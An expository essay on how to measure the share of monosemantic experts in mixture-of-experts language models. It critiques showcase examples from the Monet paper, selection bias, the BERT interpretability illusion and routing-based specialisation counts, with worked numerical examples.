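# Measuring how many experts in a mixture-of-experts model are monosemantic

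## What an expert is and what it would mean for it to be monosemantic

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token (a word or a piece of a word). This design lets developers add parameters without a matching rise in the computation per token, and many of the largest language models now use it. It also appeals to people who want to understand what happens inside a model, because if a layer sends chemical formulas to one expert and dates to another, an observer might be able to tell what each expert is for. Some researchers describe experts as monosemantic, meaning that one concept accounts for when an expert is active and what it does. Measuring how many of a model's experts are monosemantic requires fixed definitions of "expert", "active" and "one concept".

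### Inside an MoE layer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position and updates it layer by layer. Part of each update comes from attention, which moves information between positions. In an ordinary, "dense" model the rest comes from a single feed-forward network that runs in full on every token. An MoE layer has N separate feed-forward networks in its place, together with a small component, the router, that chooses among them. In the notation of Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, the layer handles an input vector x in four steps:

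1. The router computes a score for every expert.
2. The layer keeps the N_A experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. It turns the scores into routing weights g_i, usually with a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive shares. Skipped experts get g_i = 0.
4. Each selected expert computes its own output vector E_i(x), and the layer adds these vectors up in proportion to their weights:

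y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses the two with the highest router scores for each token. For some token the scores are 2.1, 0.3, 1.0 and −0.5, so experts 1 and 3 are used, and experts 2 and 4 compute nothing. A softmax over the scores of experts 1 and 3 gives routing weights of about 0.75 and 0.25. If their output vectors are E_1(x) = (4, 0) and E_3(x) = (0, 16), then y = 0.75 · (4, 0) + 0.25 · (0, 16) = (3, 4).

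In this example, expert 3 had a quarter of the weight but moved the output further than expert 1 did, because its output vector was larger. Weight and effect also differ in real models. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, an Alibaba model that uses eight experts per token. In one of its layers, the expert with the highest routing weight had 0.231 of the total weight on average. They then broke the layer's output into features (directions that each stand for something recognisable) and measured how much each expert contributed to each feature. The largest contributor supplied 0.512 of the feature on average. Herbst and colleagues point out that an expert can also be selected and then output a vector close to zero. "Active" can therefore mean either that the router selected an expert or that the expert noticeably changed the output, and an expert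 may look monosemantic under one definition but not the other.

The neurons in a typical expert are the entries of an intermediate vector h. To compute h, the expert multiplies x by two separate matrices, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of the resulting vectors, and then multiplies the two vectors together element by element. A third matrix turns h into the output E_i(x).

### Why sparse routing might make units cleaner

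A neuron is polysemantic if several unrelated concepts make it active. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, write a hidden vector as a sum, h = Σ α_i f_i + b, where f_i is the direction that represents concept i, α_i is how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so a network that stores more than m concepts must use directions that overlap. This causes interference, meaning that a measurement along f_i also picks up a little of every other concept whose direction overlaps with it.

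Three concepts can share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, any two have an inner product of −0.5. Chaudhari and colleagues measure the fraction of a dimension that a concept gets by dividing its squared length by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the concepts, itself included. Each concept here gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension, so the three together fill the two dimensions available. The arrangement works well if the concepts are rare, because two of them will seldom occur on the same token and interfere with each other.

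Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, though. Suppose one neuron computes d + e and another computes d − e, where d is the strength of "this is a date" and e is the strength of "this is about eggs". The two concepts lie at right angles, so they do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. Chaudhari and colleagues set this case aside and say that by "more monosemantic" they mean less superposition, a definition that matters when other papers cite them.

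MoE models should, the argument goes, have less polysemanticity than dense ones. A dense network runs every neuron on every token, so a neuron reserved for a rare concept uses as much computation as one in constant use, and it is more efficient for concepts to share neurons. In an MoE layer, a neuron uses no computation on tokens that the router doesn't send to its expert, which makes it practical to reserve neurons for rare concepts. Routing also reduces interference directly, since a concept stored in one expert overlaps only with the other concepts in that expert, not with everything in the layer.

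Chaudhari and colleagues tested this on toy networks that compress 100 artificial features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They compared a dense network with MoE versions of the same total size, which split the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and this number fell towards one as the number of experts grew. The dense network also reconstructed its inputs more accurately, but its advantage shrank with more experts. Routing sparsity (the ratio of active experts to all experts) stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 across the MoE versions, so this comparison is evidence more about the number of experts than about routing sparsity, which Chaudhari and colleagues credit for the effect. They did vary the ratio in even smaller networks, with two or three features and one active expert, and most experts there also showed less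 superposition than the dense version.

The effect doesn't always occur. In another of Chaudhari and colleagues' set-ups, where all features mattered equally for the task, the experts put every feature into superposition. The features in these experiments were also synthetic and independent of each other, unlike concepts in real text, and Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether the results transfer to real MoE models. Herbst and colleagues investigated this by probing neurons in full-sized models.

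### From eight experts to 262,144

Experts differ greatly in size from one model to another, and so does the number in each layer. Mixtral-8x7B, an early open MoE model, activates two of its eight experts per layer, a routing sparsity of 0.25. OLMoE, a fully open research model, has dozens of experts per layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in total, and activates eight per layer, a routing sparsity of about 0.06.

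An expert can hardly stand for one narrow concept, because a layer represents far more concepts than it has experts. Zhuo and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to describe the output of a single Qwen layer with 2^20 (about a million) features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a long list. An even split would give each of the 128 experts about 8,000 features. The researchers chose the length of the list themselves, so the exact figure means little, but every expert they looked at was a main contributor to some set of features. The features in a set often share a theme. One expert's set was mostly about Java and Android programming, and another's was mostly about geography and weather. An analyst who counts "geography and weather" as one concept will find many more monosemantic experts in the same data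 than one who doesn't.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, took this as a design problem. They argue that conventional MoE models have too few experts, so that each ends up covering unrelated things, and they built a model with 262,144 experts per layer. They display several of these, each with one apparent topic. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so a Monet layer stores 512 first parts and 512 second parts and forms an expert from every pairing (512 × 512 = 262,144). In one of the two versions of the design the expert with index (i, j) computes

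E_ij(x) = V_j σ(U_i x + b_i) + c_j

Here the first part, U_i with its constant b_i, turns the input into a few neurons, and the second part, V_j with its constant c_j, turns those neurons into an output. The function σ is nonlinear. In the other version, each part has half of the expert's neurons.

These experts share parts, so they are not independent. In the version with the formula above, experts (3, 7) and (3, 9) contain the same neurons, with the same values on every token, and differ only in what the second part does with them. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 16 neurons per expert, so one of its layers contains 512 × 16 = 8,192 distinct neurons, far fewer than it has experts. Training that changes one first part also changes all 512 experts that use it.

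Their routing weights depend on each other as well. Monet scores the two sets of parts separately and gives each pair the product of its two part weights. Say the router picks first parts 3 and 8 with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and second parts 7 and 9 with weights 0.7 and 0.3. Four experts are then active:

| | Second part 7 (0.7) | Second part 9 (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| First part 3 (0.6) | 0.42 | 0.18 |
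| First part 8 (0.4) | 0.28 | 0.12 |

The router cannot pick (3, 7) and (8, 9) here without also picking (3, 9) and (8, 7). A Monet layer runs several such selections in parallel and adds the results, which loosens the constraint without removing it. The model also reuses each set of routing weights for four consecutive layers to save computation.

A composed expert can still be monosemantic, since a pair is active only where both of its parts are, and that overlap can be much narrower than either part's own range. But because experts are composed this way, the 262,144 experts are far from being independent pieces of evidence, and any plan for sampling them has to allow for that.

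### Neurons, whole experts and groups

Papers on this subject make three claims that are easy to confuse. The neuron claim is that individual neurons inside experts are monosemantic. The expert claim is that an expert as a whole is monosemantic. The group claim is that some set of experts covers one domain, such as chemistry or Python programming, and little else.

Herbst and colleagues argue from the neuron claim to the expert claim. If an expert consists mostly of single-concept neurons, and the router sends it only a coherent family of inputs, then the expert as a whole should perform one recognisable task. They call this "modular monosemanticity". The argument depends mostly on the premise about routing, because an expert made of single-concept neurons can still contain many different concepts. They state that they do not claim experts are entirely monosemantic. Park and colleagues move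 between the expert claim and the group claim. They delete whole sets of experts associated with a domain, find that performance falls mainly in that domain, and present the result as a sign of monosemantic experts.

An invented model shows how far apart the claims are. Its training text consists of recipes, court judgments and medical notes.

Suppose each neuron in one layer of a mixture-of-experts model responds to a single concept, such as egg whites, hearsay or fractures, and training has scattered these neurons across the experts at random. Every expert then contains neurons for all three concepts. The neuron claim is true of this layer, but the expert claim is false. The group claim is also false, because any group of experts that contains the cookery neurons also contains neurons for law and medicine.

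Or suppose that an expert handles dates, which occur in all three kinds of text, and that the router also sends it some tokens about eggs. Its two neurons are the ones from earlier, d + e and d − e, and its last matrix adds them to give 2d. The egg terms cancel, so the expert changes the layer's output only on dates, although both of its neurons are polysemantic. If each of the other experts also handles one thing, such as closing brackets or plural endings, then the expert claim holds across the layer but the group claim fails, because recipes, judgments and medical notes all use every expert.

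The group claim can be true on its own. Suppose twenty experts process the medical notes and nothing else, but each expert deals with drug doses, the bones of the hand and hospital billing, and each of their neurons mixes these topics too. Deleting the twenty experts would remove the model's knowledge of medicine and leave its knowledge of recipes intact, yet none of the experts or their neurons would be monosemantic.

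### Prevalence

Prevalence, as used from here on, is about the expert claim. Let m(e) be a monosemanticity score, a number that some fixed procedure assigns to expert e and that is higher the better one concept accounts for it. Let t be a threshold. For a population of n experts, the prevalence is

p(t) = (number of experts e in the population with m(e) ≥ t) / n

Every expert counts once, however many tokens it processes. Any measure of how many experts are monosemantic depends on the choice of unit, population, score and threshold.

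In most MoE models, the unit, meaning what counts as one expert, is obvious. In Monet, it could be one of the 262,144 pairs in a layer or one of the 1,024 parts that form them, and the two choices could give very different shares of monosemantic experts. The population is the set of experts the figure is meant to describe. Zhuo and colleagues analysed three of Qwen's 48 layers, or 384 of its 6,144 experts, and the share in the other layers may not be the same.

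The toy models of Chaudhari and colleagues show how much the prevalence depends on the score and the threshold. They trained 100 small networks with ten experts each and recorded how many of the 100 input features each expert represented cleanly, that is, without superposition. If m(e) is that number, the prevalence is 53.9 per cent with t = 1 and 15.2 per cent with t = 2. In a second batch, where each expert's router weights started out pointing at a fixed set of features, the same thresholds give 66.5 and 28.3 per cent, so the second batch looks clearly more monosemantic. But a high count is a poor sign that an expert serves one concept, since an expert with four clean features handles at least four. If the score instead requires exactly one clean feature, the shares are 38.7 per cent in the first batch and 38.2 per cent in the second, almost the same. Even this score can overstate how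 many experts are monosemantic, because it ignores whatever else an expert stores in superposition.

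## What showcase examples show and why they cannot be generalised

The claim that experts are monosemantic often relies on showcase experts, a handful that researchers display because they look interpretable, each shown with the text on which it is most active. The main display in the Monet paper is worth studying closely because Park and colleagues print enough of the text for readers to check their labels.

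### Eight experts from Monet

The display contains eight experts from four models: Monet-1.4B, Monet-4.1B, CodeMonet (a version for programming), and a version of Monet-1.4B tuned for conversation. Each expert has a label and a list of its eight to ten highest-scoring tokens, each with a few words of surrounding context.

| Label | Model | Tokens in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical compounds | Monet-1.4B | 10: eight from chemical formulas or abbreviations, two from the names "Formula F1" and "Formula F2" |
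| US states | Monet-1.4B | 10: all from names of states |
| Bay areas | Monet-1.4B | 10: seven are "Water", three are "Bay" |
| Bayesian | Monet-1.4B | 10: all from "Bayes" or "Bayesian" |
| Electromagnetism | Monet-4.1B | 9: all from "Maxwell" or "Einstein" |
| String data type | CodeMonet | 9: five from character ranges such as a-z, three from names containing "String", one from the name of a clock object |
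| Cartilage | Conversational | 8: all from "cartilage" |
| Expertise | Conversational | 9: seven from "Expertise", one from "Scientist", one from "scholarship" |

Some of these lists, including "US states" and "Bayesian", fit their labels with no stray tokens. Park and colleagues also reasonably argue that the router must use context as well as spelling, because one expert is active on the token "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another is active on it in "Bayesian".

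But "Bay areas" is a doubtful label. The seven "Water" tokens come from the names of public bodies, such as the San Diego County Water Authority and the South Florida Water Management District, and one concerns El Paso, which is far from any bay. "Regional water agencies, and sometimes the Bay Area" would be more accurate, but that seems to describe two concepts.

Other labels are broader than their lists. "Surnames of two physicists" would describe the "Electromagnetism" list just as well. A different problem is that the nine tokens in the "Expertise" list probably amount to about three independent observations. Seven of them come from lines that begin with "Expertise:", and the surrounding text mentions natural causes of death, an Iraqi nuclear scientist and biological warfare, so these seven probably all come from one web page about dead scientists.

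Park and colleagues also had the model describe the two conversational experts. They averaged the vectors of the tokens that activate the expert, substituted the average for X in the question "What is the meaning of the word X?", and let the model complete the answer. They write that this explains one expert as "Cartilage", but none of the four descriptions they print contains that word. Two are about a thin membrane that covers or protects organs, and another is about a tough outer layer of cells. Only the remaining one, about a flexible, often gelatinous substance that supports tissues, comes close to describing cartilage. They acknowledge in their limitations section that they have demonstrated these self-explained experts only qualitatively and that quantitative evaluation remains open.

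### The choice of experts, inputs and labels

Whoever prepares showcase examples chooses which experts to show, which inputs to show for each expert, and how to label each expert after looking at the inputs. Each choice can make the experts look more monosemantic than they are.

Monet's layers share routing weights in groups of four, so the 24 layers of Monet-1.4B have six sets of 262,144 entries that Park and colleagues could have displayed, or about 1.6 million. The four models together have about 6.8 million. The paper contains no rule for choosing the eight it displays. Each entry also stands for four experts with different parameters, one in each layer of the group. All four have the same list of tokens, even if they do different things with their input.

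The choice of inputs is easier to overlook. The ten tokens in the "US states" list all have routing weights between 76 and 81 per cent, so the list does not show what the expert handles at 40 per cent or at 5. Suppose an expert is active on 10,000 tokens. The 200 with the highest weights are names of states, and the other 9,800 are a mixture of verbs, prices and football scores. A list of its ten highest-weighted tokens would contain only names of states, although these make up 2 per cent of the tokens it processes.

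A list of top tokens also covers only tokens sent to one expert, so it cannot show what share of a concept's tokens that expert receives. Park and colleagues write that CodeMonet "consistently maps string-related knowledge" to one expert, whatever the programming language. To check this, a researcher would have to sample code that handles strings and measure how much of it the router sends to that expert. The display could contain the same nine tokens even if the expert received only one string in a thousand. It also contains nothing about outputs, so it is evidence about when an expert is active but not about what it does, which is the other half of the definition.

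The further experts in the paper's appendix show how much our judgement of an expert depends on its label. Park and colleagues list these experts by domain, so each label is a fixed category rather than a phrase fitted to the tokens. One of the experts under "Biology" has 19 tokens in its list. Five come from text about wild species or extinction, and the other 14 come from words such as "tortoiseshell", "tortilla", "torture", "suture" and "agriculture". It fails as a biology expert, but all 14 words contain the letters "tort" or "tur", so someone who wrote the label after looking at the list could call it an expert on that spelling and be right about 14 of the 19 tokens. That is a higher share than in the "Bay areas" list, where "Bay" accounts for only three tokens out of ten.

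For other experts in the appendix, it is hard to find any label that fits. One under "Economics" has 13 tokens from "Obama" or "Obamacare", five from words that begin with "Ins" (including "Insider", "Insulate" and the "Inspector" in "Inspector Morse") and one from "bestie". The appendix also covers a version of Monet that processes images as well as text. In its "Bridges" expert, the highest-scoring text token is the end of the word "crater", and four more of the 15 text tokens come from the Matterhorn, a hollow tree, a crag and another crater.

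### Top examples from a different corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how far researchers can trust a list of top-activating examples. BERT, an early Google language model, is dense, meaning it has no experts. They looked at which sentences most strongly activated one of its neurons in text from different sources. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or talks about a football stadium. In those from novels, somebody was taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase. Each list suggests an obvious label, but the three labels have nothing in common.

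To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues collected 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random portion of Wikipedia, and novels. They represented each sentence by one vector from BERT's last layer. They picked neurons at random to avoid favouring appealing examples. For each neuron, they took the ten sentences from a corpus on which it was most active.

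Two other kinds of list served as comparisons. One contained the ten sentences furthest along a random direction in the vector space, and the other contained ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators looked at each list and noted whether the sentences shared a pattern. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether a list contained top examples or a random draw.

| Ten sentences in the list | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
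|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a random neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Top examples have more in common than random sentences do, but the annotators found patterns along random directions about as often as for neurons. Random directions are chosen without regard to what the model learned, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten examples is not evidence that the neuron has a special role. The patterns also changed with the corpus, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora.

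Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by the geometry of the vectors. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. The four corpora also occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different cluster of sentences at its edge. Unusual sentences dominate many of the top-ten lists. In the Quora corpus, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion remained when the researchers removed the most distant 1 per cent or 10 per cent of sentences.

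The number of patterns found also depended on who read the lists. One annotator found 0.56 per list and another found 1.6. Annotators disagreed most often on the random sentences, which had the fewest patterns to find.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. In any single corpus, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron-word pairings showed such a trend, against 1.7 per cent expected by chance. In all four corpora, 1.9 per cent did, where chance would give practically none. Some of what a neuron tracks is therefore stable, but most of what a researcher would infer from one corpus doesn't carry over to the others.

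This applies to experts because a router scores each expert by taking the inner product of the input vector with that expert's own vector, the same calculation Bolukbasi and colleagues used to rank sentences along a direction. A Monet expert's weight comes from two such scores. A comparable baseline for Monet would use random vectors in the router and check how coherent the top tokens seem. Park and colleagues report no such baseline, and they take each expert's tokens from only one corpus (web pages for the general models and source code for CodeMonet).

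The illusion could be weaker in Monet for two reasons. An expert is inactive on most tokens, whereas a BERT neuron has some value on every sentence. The Monet lists also consist of single tokens in context, not vectors that summarise whole sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest repeating their analysis on token-level vectors. The size of the effect in MoE models is therefore an open question, but the BERT result is enough to make a shared topic among an expert's top ten tokens poor evidence that the expert stands for that topic.

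### What eight clean experts are worth as evidence

All eight experts in a display might count as monosemantic by whatever score and threshold the reader prefers. Even then, the display is evidence that monosemantic experts are common only to the extent that it would have been less likely if they were rare.

Eight monosemantic experts could be picked for display from a Monet layer of 262,144 experts whether 90 per cent of them were monosemantic or only 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, the layer would contain about 2,600 monosemantic experts, enough to fill more than 300 displays of eight.

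If the researchers drew eight experts at random, the probability that all eight are clean is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, at the high prevalence and 0.01^8, or 10^-16, at the low one. Eight clean experts would then be about 4 × 10^15 times more likely at the high prevalence, and a reader could dismiss the low figure. If the researchers instead searched the whole layer for the best eight, they were certain to find eight clean ones at either prevalence. The ratio is then 1, so the display should not change how likely a reader thinks each figure is.

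Real displays may well fall somewhere in between, because nobody reads 262,144 lists of tokens. A researcher might look through a random batch and keep the best eight. The probability that the batch contains at least eight clean experts then depends on its size:

| How the researchers got their eight | Probability at 90% prevalence | Probability at 1% prevalence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew eight at random | 0.43 | 10^-16 | 4 × 10^15 |
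| Kept the best of 100 | about 1 | 0.000008 | about 120,000 |
| Kept the best of 1,000 | about 1 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| Kept the best of all 262,144 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Eight good experts picked from a hundred would still be strong evidence against a prevalence of 1 per cent, while eight picked from a thousand would be almost no evidence against it. A reader who doesn't know how many experts the researchers looked at cannot tell which case applies, and can infer only a minimum. If the eight Monet entries are clean, at least eight of about 6.8 million experts are, or one in 850,000.

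The flaws in the Monet display also aren't evidence that clean experts are scarce, because Park and colleagues may not have been looking for the eight cleanest. "Bay areas" seems to have been included alongside "Bayesian" to make the point about context, and they may have passed over thousands of cleaner experts that didn't illustrate a particular point.

### The dispute over qualitative evidence

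Before Monet, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers who study neural networks rely too heavily on intuition and too rarely state falsifiable hypotheses. They said that displays of single neurons encourage people to assume that the displayed inputs are typical of the neuron, that the neuron does a distinct part of the network's work, and that the neuron is typical of the network. The same assumptions are open to question for Monet's experts. They also warned that people who judge results by eye can unintentionally pick flattering cases or see what they already believe.

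Leavitt and Morcos's main cautionary example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision, such as the ears in a picture of a cat. They recount that other researchers reset a network's parameters or trained it on shuffled labels, and found that several saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The methods tended to emphasise edges, which people also notice, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they reflected anything the network had learned. Similarly, people who looked at the results for random directions in BERT found patterns that did not depend on the unit they were supposed to explain.

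Selecting examples can also mislead researchers about which methods to develop. If they judge an architecture by its best experts, they will prefer one that produces a few strikingly monosemantic experts to one that makes the typical expert somewhat more monosemantic. That preference is a mistake for anyone who wants to inspect a model for faults, because a fault may well involve an expert that nobody would choose to display.

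In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn defend a larger role for qualitative work. They argue that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and it took many decades to turn into tools such as white blood cell counts. Another was the discovery of spectral lines, the bright or dark lines that chemical elements produce in light. Olah and Jermyn say these became properly quantitative only when the physicist Niels Bohr used them to work out how electrons orbit an atom. They suggest that qualitative results may be more central to interpretability than people from other fields are used to.

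Showcase examples are useful because a single example can prove that something exists or refute a universal claim. The "US states" expert proves that a Monet expert's highest-scoring tokens can all belong to one topic. The expert with "Obamacare" and "Inspector Morse" in its list is strong evidence against the idea that every Monet expert is monosemantic, which a reader could easily take from the paper's full title, *Mixture of Monosemantic Experts for Transformers*.

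Examples also suggest hypotheses. The two "Bay" experts suggest that the router separates the meanings of an ambiguous word, which can be tested on a few hundred other words. Examples can expose a bad metric too. A statistic that counts the "tortoiseshell" expert as a biology expert is flawed, and the quickest way to find this out is to read the tokens.

Leavitt and Morcos would accept much of this. They call intuition essential, and they want researchers to use it to form hypotheses that they then test. The remaining dispute is about how much anyone may conclude before testing, and the critics are right about prevalence. Nobody could tell from the discovery of the white blood cell how many there are in a drop of blood. A count needs a rule for recognising the cells and a drop that was not chosen for its contents. When Park and colleagues write "Our experts exhibit monosemanticity", they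 could mean some, most or all experts. Their display supports "some", and only for the tokens with the highest weights.

Replacing the examples with numbers doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose someone scored all 262,144 experts in a layer by how many of their ten highest-weighted tokens share a topic. The choice of experts could no longer distort the result, but the imaginary expert that processes 200 names of states and 9,800 unrelated tokens would still get a perfect score.

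## Counting specialised experts from routing statistics

Counting across every expert avoids the selection bias of showing hand-picked examples, and routing statistics make this possible with little compute. A researcher runs labelled text through the model and records which experts the router uses for each kind of text. This measures specialisation, or how far an expert's inputs or outputs differ from the layer's average.

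### Monet's twofold rule

Park and colleagues sorted the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into 14 domains such as biology, law and history. They labelled a Monet expert as specialised in a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. They counted all other experts as generalists. No expert can be labelled as specialised in more than one domain, so the domain counts can be added without counting any expert twice.

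In Monet-1.4B, the counts add up to 497,857 of the 1.57 million entries in the six routing sets, or about 32 per cent. History has the most (118,407), and the catch-all domain "Other" has the fewest (11,045).

The rule is lenient. Suppose an expert's routing probability is 2 per cent on biology questions and 1 per cent in each of the other 13 domains. It passes as a biology expert, but if every domain supplies the same amount of text, only 2/15 (13 per cent) of its routing weight falls on biology. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) uses a rule for languages that can be much stricter. An expert counts as exclusive to a language only if that language dominates the expert's routing frequency, and the threshold for dominance is adjustable. A threshold of one half would exclude the biology expert.

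The count also depends on the list of domains. An expert on human anatomy might be used equally for biology and health and so fail the rule, but it would pass if the researchers merged the two domains. For CodeMonet, Park and colleagues used six programming languages, although the training data covers about 86. They assigned 175,082 experts to JavaScript, over three times as many as to Python. Some of the JavaScript experts may specialise in a similar language that isn't on the list, such as TypeScript.

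### Why the dense model has more specialists

Park and colleagues did the same kind of count for OLMoE and for a dense LLaMA-architecture model they trained on the same data as Monet. The sum for LLaMA assumes that each neuron belongs to at most one domain, which the twofold rule would ensure.

| Model | Unit | Average share per domain | Sum over 14 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet-1.4B | Expert | 2.2% | about 31% |
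| LLaMA 1.3B (dense) | Neuron | 6% | about 84% |
| OLMoE | Expert | 0% | 0% |

If a larger share of specialised units meant a more monosemantic model, the dense LLaMA model, at 84 per cent, would be more monosemantic than Monet, at 31 per cent. Park and colleagues instead interpret LLaMA's figure as a sign of "possible feature entanglement", meaning that the same neurons mix knowledge from different domains. But they also attribute OLMoE's 0 per cent to polysemanticity, so they take both 0 and 84 per cent to indicate polysemantic units and 31 per cent to indicate monosemantic ones. The share can't measure the prevalence of monosemantic units unless a higher figure consistently means more of them, or consistently means fewer. Their case for Monet rests on what happened when they deleted the selected units.

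The three figures are also based on different quantities. For Monet, the rule compares routing probabilities, which are never negative. For LLaMA, Park and colleagues used neuron activations, whose average can be close to zero. A neuron that averages 0.02 on law and 0.01 on history has a twofold ratio even if its values on single tokens vary a hundred times as much. No expert in OLMoE passed, so they assigned experts to domains by how often each one was the most active. Park and colleagues call their selection criteria "basic and minimal".

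### Twofold ratios by chance

An expert that processes few tokens can easily pass the twofold rule by luck. Take an expert with no preference at all, and suppose that the 14 domains supply equal amounts of text. If it processes five tokens, it might get two from history and one each from law, physics and business. The ratio is then two to one, so it counts as a history expert. The probability that some domain reaches a twofold lead depends on the number of tokens:

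| Tokens the expert processes | Probability that it passes by chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 49% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 100 | under 1% |

Park and colleagues averaged routing probabilities instead of counting tokens, but this doesn't remove the problem. An expert's average for a domain can depend on a handful of tokens where its weight is near 80 per cent, if its weight is close to zero on all the others.

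Sampling noise has a larger effect in small domains. "Other" contains 2,343 questions, while Engineering contains only 145. Suppose that questions average 100 tokens and that the router selects an expert for one token in 10,000, whatever the domain. On average, the expert will process about 23 tokens from "Other" but only 1.45 from Engineering. About 18 per cent of the time, it will process three or more engineering tokens, which is enough to at least double its measured rate in that domain.

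Chance matters much less in OLMoE, where each token uses eight of the 64 experts in a layer, so the average expert processes one token in eight. The zero there probably means that no expert has a twofold preference for any of the 14 domains. It is unknown how much of Monet's 31 per cent is due to chance, but one could measure this with a null baseline, by shuffling the domain labels across the questions, applying the rule again and counting the experts that still pass.

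In Monet, the routing weight of a composed expert is the product of the weights of its two parts, so an expert can pass the rule even if neither part does. If each part gets 1.5 times as much weight on biology as on any other domain, the pair has a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and passes, as long as the two weights vary independently within each domain. A single strongly skewed part can also produce many specialists. If a first part has a ratio of three and the second parts have no preference, all 512 pairs that contain it could count as biology experts. Thirteen such parts would be enough to produce the roughly 6,600 biology experts that Monet-1.4B has per routing set.

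### Divergence from the layer's average

Herbst and colleagues took their categories from the model instead of using human domains. A language model's output matrix has one vector for each token in its vocabulary, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar vectors. Herbst and colleagues grouped these vectors into k clusters, with k set to 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000. At k = 5,000, one cluster for OLMoE contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey", and another contains words for graphics processors and textures.

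They then compared how an expert's tokens are distributed over the clusters, P, with the distribution for the layer as a whole, Q. For this they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P_i log₂(P_i / M_i) + ½ Σ Q_i log₂(Q_i / M_i)

A score of 0 means that the expert's tokens have the same mix of clusters as the layer's, and a score of 1 means that the two share no clusters. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. Suppose there are only two clusters, code and everything else, and code makes up 10 per cent of the layer's tokens. An expert that gets half of its tokens from code receives five times the usual share, yet it scores only about 0.15.

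Herbst and colleagues calculated this score in two ways. Routing specialisation uses the tokens that the router sends to the expert. Functional specialisation uses the next tokens that the expert makes more likely, which they found by multiplying its output by the output matrix. The second method is unreliable in early layers, whose outputs are still far from a prediction of the next token, so they relied on it only in the middle and late layers.

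A small sample will differ from the layer's average by chance, so a score above zero doesn't by itself show specialisation. Herbst and colleagues therefore compared each expert with a simulated random expert, which draws the same number of tokens from the layer's overall mix. This baseline is an advantage over the twofold rule. When there are many clusters, the random expert's score depends heavily on the number of tokens. If 5,000 clusters were equally common, a random expert with 10,000 tokens would score about 0.12. With 125,000 tokens, an even share of the million that Herbst and colleagues ran through OLMoE, it would score about 0.007.

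In OLMoE, routing specialisation was highest in some early layers and again in the middle of the network, while functional specialisation rose steeply in the late layers. The late-layer scores were much higher with 5,000 clusters than with ten. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the late-layer experts carry out narrow tasks, because an expert on a broad domain should score high with ten clusters.

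I doubt that the comparison can support this.

When the vocabulary is split into ten clusters, the only example Herbst and colleagues give is a group of word stems that includes "analys", "synth" and "walked", which does not correspond to a subject. An expert devoted to biology could get a low score on clusters like these. Finer clusters also tend to raise the score of any expert that has some preference, because merging categories can only hide differences between them.

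### The LaTeX expert and the role-playing-game expert

Herbst and colleagues examine two late-layer experts from OLMoE in detail. One closes brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. The other completes role-playing game jargon, with tokens such as "raid", "spell" and "DR" (damage reduction).

| Clusters (k) | LaTeX: routed tokens | LaTeX: promoted tokens | Games: routed tokens | Games: promoted tokens |
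|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.106 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.060 | 0.156 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.102 | 0.417 |

Both experts promote a much more unusual mix of tokens than they receive. Monet's rule uses only routing statistics, so it can miss such a difference.

The routing score depends only on which tokens an expert receives, not on the text around them, so these experts may receive specialised text despite their low scores. The games expert mostly receives connecting words such as "and", "of" and "into", which belong to the same clusters whether they come from a rulebook or a tax return. An expert that processed these words only in texts about games would get the same routing score as one that processed them everywhere.

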